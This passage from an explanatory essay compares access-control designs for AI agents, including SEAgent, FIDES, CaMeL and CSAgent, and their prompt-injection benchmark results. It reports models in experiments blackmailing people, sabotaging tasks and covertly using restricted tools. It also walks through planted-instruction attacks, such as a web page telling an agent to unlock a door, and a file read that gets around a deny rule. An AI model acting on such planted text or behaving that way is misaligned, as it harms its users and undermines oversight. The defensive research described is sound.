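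A deny rule may also cover less than its wording suggests. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file blocks the agent's file tools and the commands Claude Code recognizes, but not a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox to stop every process from reaching the file.

### Permissions on specific resources

AC4A lets a user grant much narrower rights. Each application arranges its data as a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a request, the application reports what access the request needs, and AC4A allows it only if the user has granted all of that access. On web pages, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission to use.

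Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a flight booking that involved an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could read that month but not July, and could not add an event on 29 June. Permission to view flights did not let it book one, and permission to book a particular flight did not let it read the user's credit card. The demonstration showed that the checks worked as designed but did not measure how well they resist attacks.

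AC4A depends on each application to describe its requests correctly. If a calendar reports that a request needs only January when it also reads February, AC4A will not detect the extra access. Parts of a web page that nobody has mapped stay visible to the agent. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to change one event could later delete another on the same date. Sharma and Grossman assume that users grant the permissions, but note that a company could leave this to supervisors or its legal department. AC4A can therefore enforce permissions under either discretionary or central control.

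### Policies that a language model writes

Choosing such narrow permissions by hand for every task is tedious, so some designs have a language model write them into a policy. Attackers can then target that model, because text that misleads it could give them access to everything the policy protects. Sharma and Grossman describe Conseca, whose policy-writing model receives only trusted information, such as the user's request and the state of the system, and no web pages or other outside content. The model writes a temporary policy for the task, and ordinary code checks each tool call against it.

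Progent also uses ordinary code for the checking, and its policies can restrict a tool's inputs, such as the recipients of an email. Sharma and Grossman say developers write these policies, but Gong and colleagues group Progent with systems that generate policies as the agent runs.

Keeping outside content from the policy writer can make the policy too loose or too strict. If Doe asks an agent to pay the bills in her inbox, a policy-writing model that cannot read the emails cannot identify whom the agent should pay. It must either permit payments to anyone or block some that Doe wants.

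Gong and colleagues object that writing policies during a task is slow and unreliable. When they had a model write policies for the same functions several times at its least random setting, the policies' average similarity was only about 0.76 out of 1. Their system, CSAgent, has the policies written while developers build the application. They cite mandatory access control as an inspiration and compare their approach to SELinux, where administrators and developers also write the policy in advance.

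In CSAgent, a language model reads an application's documentation or source code, predicts why users might call each function, and writes the conditions a call must meet for each purpose. For example, a request to clear temporary files lets the agent delete only old files in temporary folders. For a request to delete a particular file, the user must have named that file. Developers can review and correct these policies before release. When the agent runs, another model matches the user's request to one of the listed purposes, and code checks the conditions for that purpose. A malicious web page can still mislead the agent, but it cannot alter an existing policy, and the check relies on the user's request and trusted system data.

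Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks across three sets of tests. This figure comes from a geometric mean, which favours the best result; a simple average gives about 98.9%. The most demanding tests came from AgentDojo, where agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. The middle column shows a comparison system that Gong and colleagues built along the lines of Progent and Conseca:

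| AgentDojo | No protection | Policy written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks that succeeded** | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| **User tasks completed under attack** | 53.75% | 33.21% | 35.48% |
| **Added running time** | none | 103.98% | 48.46% |

CSAgent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent mainly because it treats email and web content as untrusted and blocks actions that depend on that content. The tests ended each task at the first blocked action, but a real user could approve the action and continue. The agent would then complete some of the tasks it failed in the tests, but security would again depend on the judgement of a user who may be tired.

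The other two test sets were less realistic because Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with mismatched actions instead of planting instructions. They also offer a formal proof that CSAgent never runs an unsafe action, but it assumes that the policies capture every safety condition, which they concede is unrealistic. Some attacks got past the first version of the policies and failed only after a round of revision.

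### Central control and user choice

The case for central control starts from the damage an agent could do with access it legitimately holds. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies and contractors should treat AI models as they treat staff who could leak secrets or sabotage work. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and covertly tried to use restricted tools. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment, but point out that insider-threat programmes mostly cover only people. They recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that still work when the first two fail. The US military already runs AI models on Impact Level 6 networks, whose security baseline does not require mandatory access control.

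An employee who gives an agent too much access also endangers colleagues and customers, who had no say in the decision. This is a strong reason for an employer to set limits that employees cannot lift. The reason is much weaker when people use an agent to manage their own calendar and money, since they bear most of the risk themselves.

Users also know things that no central rule can include. Whether an agent should delete a file depends on what its user is trying to do, and an administrator who cannot know this must either permit too much or block useful work. In AgentDojo's tests based on the messaging service Slack, CSAgent stopped every attack, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. Employees whose agents fail that often have a reason to move to tools their employer does not control.

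The Orange Book's combination of the two controls suits most workplaces, with the employer setting the outer limits and users choosing what to permit within them. Claude Code and Codex already allow this for an agent's actions. But their permission rules mainly cover tools, files, commands and network addresses, and do not track data after an agent has read it. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can put the records in an email, unless a human or a reviewing model notices.

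## Rules that follow the data an agent has read

A list of approved tools controls each action separately, but the danger often comes from one action leading to another. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read web pages and to send emails, but it should not send an email because of text planted on a page.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of abilities instead. Until models can reliably refuse prompt injection, Meta advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three abilities in a session (processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally) and to supervise any agent that needs all three. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned that attackers can steal data from an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication.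 OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that restricts outside communication by limiting outbound requests, but also removes some useful features.

These limits are blunt, because an email assistant needs all three abilities for its ordinary work. Information flow control is more selective. It tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go, so an agent can start with all its tools and lose access to some only after it reads something secret or untrustworthy.

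### Integrity labels

Bell–LaPadula labels protect only secrecy, so they could stop Doe's agent from sending a secret file to Drake, but not from following instructions on Drake's web page to delete Doe's calendar.

In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, designed a model that guards against corruption as Bell–LaPadula guards against disclosure. Its labels record integrity, or how trustworthy the data or subject is. Its rules reverse Bell–LaPadula's, so a subject may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. *SPA* (2026) applies both models to agents, with one label to keep sensitive data from unauthorised destinations and another to keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

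Under Biba's strict rules, a high-integrity agent could not read the public web at all. A variant called the low-water mark lets the agent read a page but lowers its integrity to match:

agent's new integrity = min(agent's old integrity, page's integrity)

The agent may then continue to work, but not take actions that require high integrity.

### How SEAgent works

SEAgent is one of the few AI systems whose designers use the term "mandatory access control". Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, modelled SEAgent's policy language on SELinux and based two of its labels on Bell–LaPadula and Biba.

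Each tool has five labels. Three describe the operation: what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), and how sensitive it is (low, moderate or high). The other two describe the integrity of what the tool returns (trusted or unfiltered) and whether it is general or personal. Databases have the last two labels, and agents have only the integrity label.

While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passed between users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each transfer. A policy describes a path through the graph, sets conditions on the labels along it, and gives an outcome: allow, deny or ask the user. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific, and applies the first match.

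Suppose Doe asks her agent to look up a plumber's opening hours, and Drake has planted an instruction on the plumber's page to unlock Doe's front door.

1. SEAgent draws an arrow from Doe to the agent.
2. The agent calls a web tool, which has the labels external and unfiltered. When the page comes back, SEAgent adds an arrow from the web tool to the agent.
3. The agent follows the planted instruction and requests the door tool, which has the labels physical, execute and high sensitivity.
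4. SEAgent finds the path from the web tool, through the agent, to the door tool. One of its policies denies any path from an external, unfiltered source to a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity. The door stays locked and Doe gets a warning.

SEAgent does not have to judge whether the page is malicious, so it would also stop the agent from opening the door if Doe had asked the agent to check a courier's web page and let the driver in.

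The graph can also expose an untrusted agent that uses another agent's permissions. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a search agent from an unverified source asks a smart-lock agent to open the door. The lock agent has permission to do so, but SEAgent blocks the request because the path starts at an untrusted agent. Ji and colleagues intend the wildcard in their policies to cover indirect routes like this one, but their published algorithm matches a pattern only to paths of the same length. An organisation using it would need to check that it also blocks longer chains.

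SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's working context after each request. If it kept the graph, an earlier web search could block a later, unrelated action. But if it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted during an earlier request could still take effect, with no path leading back to its source. When a new request depends on earlier results, a language model selects items from a stored history, and SEAgent restores those items along with arrows from their sources.

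### What the tests measured

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT (which runs each tool in its own compartment), and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests. Both sets are older than SEAgent, so their attacks do not target mistakes in its labels or gaps in its policies.

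Ji and colleagues give no task completion rate for AgentDojo. This matters because an agent that refuses every action would also score 0% on attacks. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks without attacks, in two ways. In a reconstructed version, they condensed each conversation into a single request and switched off SEAgent's memory. In the original version, they kept the conversations and switched it on. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls:

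| Tools needed | Reconstructed, unprotected | Reconstructed, SEAgent | Original, unprotected | Original, SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| **Two** | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| **Three or more** | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

With memory, SEAgent's average was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but SEAgent lost about a third of correct calls on two-tool tasks, which the average doesn't show. One possible cause is that the memory model sometimes leaves out a result that the next step needs.

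The reconstructed test produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in a real deployment. That would stop the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let text planted there trigger sensitive actions.

Ji and colleagues separately tested SEAgent with teams of agents, but without labels or policies, because the simulated tools lacked enough detail to label. They measured only SEAgent's overhead and the effect of its memory, so the test provides no evidence about the policies.

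### Is SEAgent mandatory?

SEAgent has mixed results on NIST's five questions. It resembles a reference monitor in that an agent cannot edit the labels or policies, and ordinary code outside the model checks the agent's requests.

SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy. Suppose Doe's agent reads a personal file on her computer and uploads it through a web form. One of the four tested policies stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, but it covers no other tool. The other three apply only to paths that start at an external unfiltered tool, an unfiltered database or an unverified agent. No policy covers the upload, so it goes ahead. Bell–LaPadula compares labels on every access, so it does not need a new rule for each new route out of the system.

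Users may also be able to change the policies. When the outcome is "ask", Doe can block the action, allow it once or always allow the pattern. The last choice adds a permanent policy that overrides the old one, so Doe becomes a policy administrator and control over that pattern is discretionary. A "deny" policy gives her none of these choices, and all four tested policies are deny policies. An organisation could therefore get much closer to mandatory control by using only deny policies and preventing users from editing them.

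The labels may also be wrong. Ji and colleagues had a language model draft them and people check them. They compared the model's labels for 80 tools with labels that people had assigned independently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model rated a web navigation tool as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could help with phishing. The policy against untrusted web content would not have covered that tool if the model's label had stood.

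Each tool's labels are fixed, so an email tool has the same integrity label whether a message comes from Doe's manager or from Drake. An agent could also copy web text into a note and read it back later through a tool whose output counts as trusted, in effect relabelling the text. Labelling all notes as unfiltered avoids this but makes Doe's own notes count as untrusted. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy. A tool that secretly did more than its labels indicate would be as dangerous as a trusted subject with hidden code.

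### FIDES, CaMeL and completed tasks

FIDES, a Microsoft system, labels the data instead of the tool, down to single fields such as an email's subject line. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two main policies. One permits an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The other permits sending data only to people who may already read it.

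FIDES also hides untrusted data from the model that plans the work. If Doe asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and stores a summary in another variable. The planning model then sends that variable to the colleague. Text planted in an email could spoil the summary, but it could not change the recipient or start another action.

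On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The cost appears in the share of tasks that each completed when nobody was attacking, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic agent, no checks** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
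| **Basic agent, with checks** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| **FIDES, with checks** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

In some of these failures, the policy worked as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against prompt injection forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less performance.

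CaMeL, another 2025 system, also separates a planning model from a second model that reads untrusted text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planning model inspect hidden data if it accepts tighter restrictions afterwards. The paper reports a loss in completed tasks of up to 30% for such systems on AgentDojo, somewhat less than the GPT-4o averages above suggest.

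Fixing an agent's plan in advance does not protect the data later used to carry it out. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask CaMeL to give a family member access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Text planted in the message substituted another ID, so CaMeL carried out the correct plan for the wrong person. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's intended request, because the correct ID also came from the message.

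Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, object that such comparisons are unfair to information flow control because the unprotected agent gets credit for tasks that would, in practice, require a person to approve its actions. They measured the share of tasks each agent could complete without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every important action completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their new system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia does better partly because its planning model is given the policies and can avoid reading untrusted data when the task does not require it.

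This is a fair correction for businesses that would otherwise require approvals. It matters less to users who let agents run without approvals, since their agents would complete fewer tasks. The approach has nonetheless moved beyond research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers could use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework.

FIDES stops an agent from sending secret data directly, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this indirect leak because doing so would mean banning almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

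### Label creep

Labels that follow data tend to become more restrictive over time. Clark Weissman described an early example in 1969, the high-water mark rule, under which a file takes on the highest security level that its user has open. If someone writing a Confidential report checks an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. If a colleague then checks it while writing a Secret report, it becomes Secret, and eventually only people with Top Secret clearance can open it.

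An agent's conversation can go the same way. Suppose Doe's agent reads one document that Doe and her manager may see and another that Doe and a client may see. FIDES lets only people who may read both documents see text derived from them:

{Doe, manager} ∩ {Doe, client} = {Doe}

The agent can no longer send its summary to the manager or the client, even if the summary uses only one of the documents. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the system cannot easily determine which document influenced which sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless.

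FIDES slows this creep by keeping data in variables, and SEAgent does so by clearing its graph after each request. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that confines the restrictions to a sub-agent, which can use tools freely until it reads untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that estimate how much of the original information remains in an output. These would block less legitimate work, but someone would have to decide how much leakage to accept.

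### Human and model judgement

Some work requires exceptions under any design. An agent may need to send part of a confidential report to a client, which is called declassification. It may also need to follow instructions in an outsider's email, which requires endorsement, the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Labels record where data came from, but that information isn't enough to determine whether an exception is wise.

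FIDES can make narrow exceptions automatically. If the planning model's next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model can answer only yes or no. A policy may accept this answer because a single bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction. The answer could still be wrong if text in the email misled the second model.

Prudentia leaves endorsement to the user. If a trusted colleague emails Doe a list of ten jobs, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if someone has planted an eleventh job in the email, her endorsement covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues left out an equivalent option for declassification. They argue that the decision to release private information depends so much on the situation that users should approve each disclosure separately.

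Their security results assume that people reviewing important actions would stop the harmful ones, which is doubtful. Willison discusses a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused, whereas Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

These results also raise the question of whether agents need information flow control at all. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. Other model-based defences have done worse. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, OpenAI's automated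 attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A reviewing model may be the better choice for everyday coding, where strict labels would block much useful work. For an agent that handles medical records or payments, a fixed rule has the advantage that persuasive text cannot override it, provided the labels and policies are right.

### Redaction instead of refusal

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a choice between allowing and denying access is too coarse for agents. It proposes a separate reasoning engine that decides how much to reveal based on who is asking, why and in what setting. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a quarterly financial report. The manager gets specific figures and client information, while the analyst gets an overview that leaves out the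 sensitive figures, masks client names and describes company strategy only in general terms.

This addresses a weakness of labels. If the whole report carries one label, a strict rule keeps all of it from the analyst, even though much of it may be harmless. Labelling each section separately would help, but works poorly when a sensitive fact affects the wording of every paragraph.

However, rewriting a confidential report for someone who is not allowed to read it is declassification, and here a model would do it. The engine has to read the whole report and identify everything sensitive in it. If it misses something, the analyst receives the secret in a document that looks safe. The analyst could also request several differently worded summaries and combine them to recover what each one left out. Li and colleagues want to keep the engine partly insulated from the main model and combine its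 judgement with formal rules. They have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that suitable policy languages and benchmarks do not yet exist.

An organisation could use such an engine within mandatory limits. A central policy would specify which documents the engine may rewrite and for whom, and block the rest. The engine's mistakes could then expose only material that the organisation had already decided to risk.
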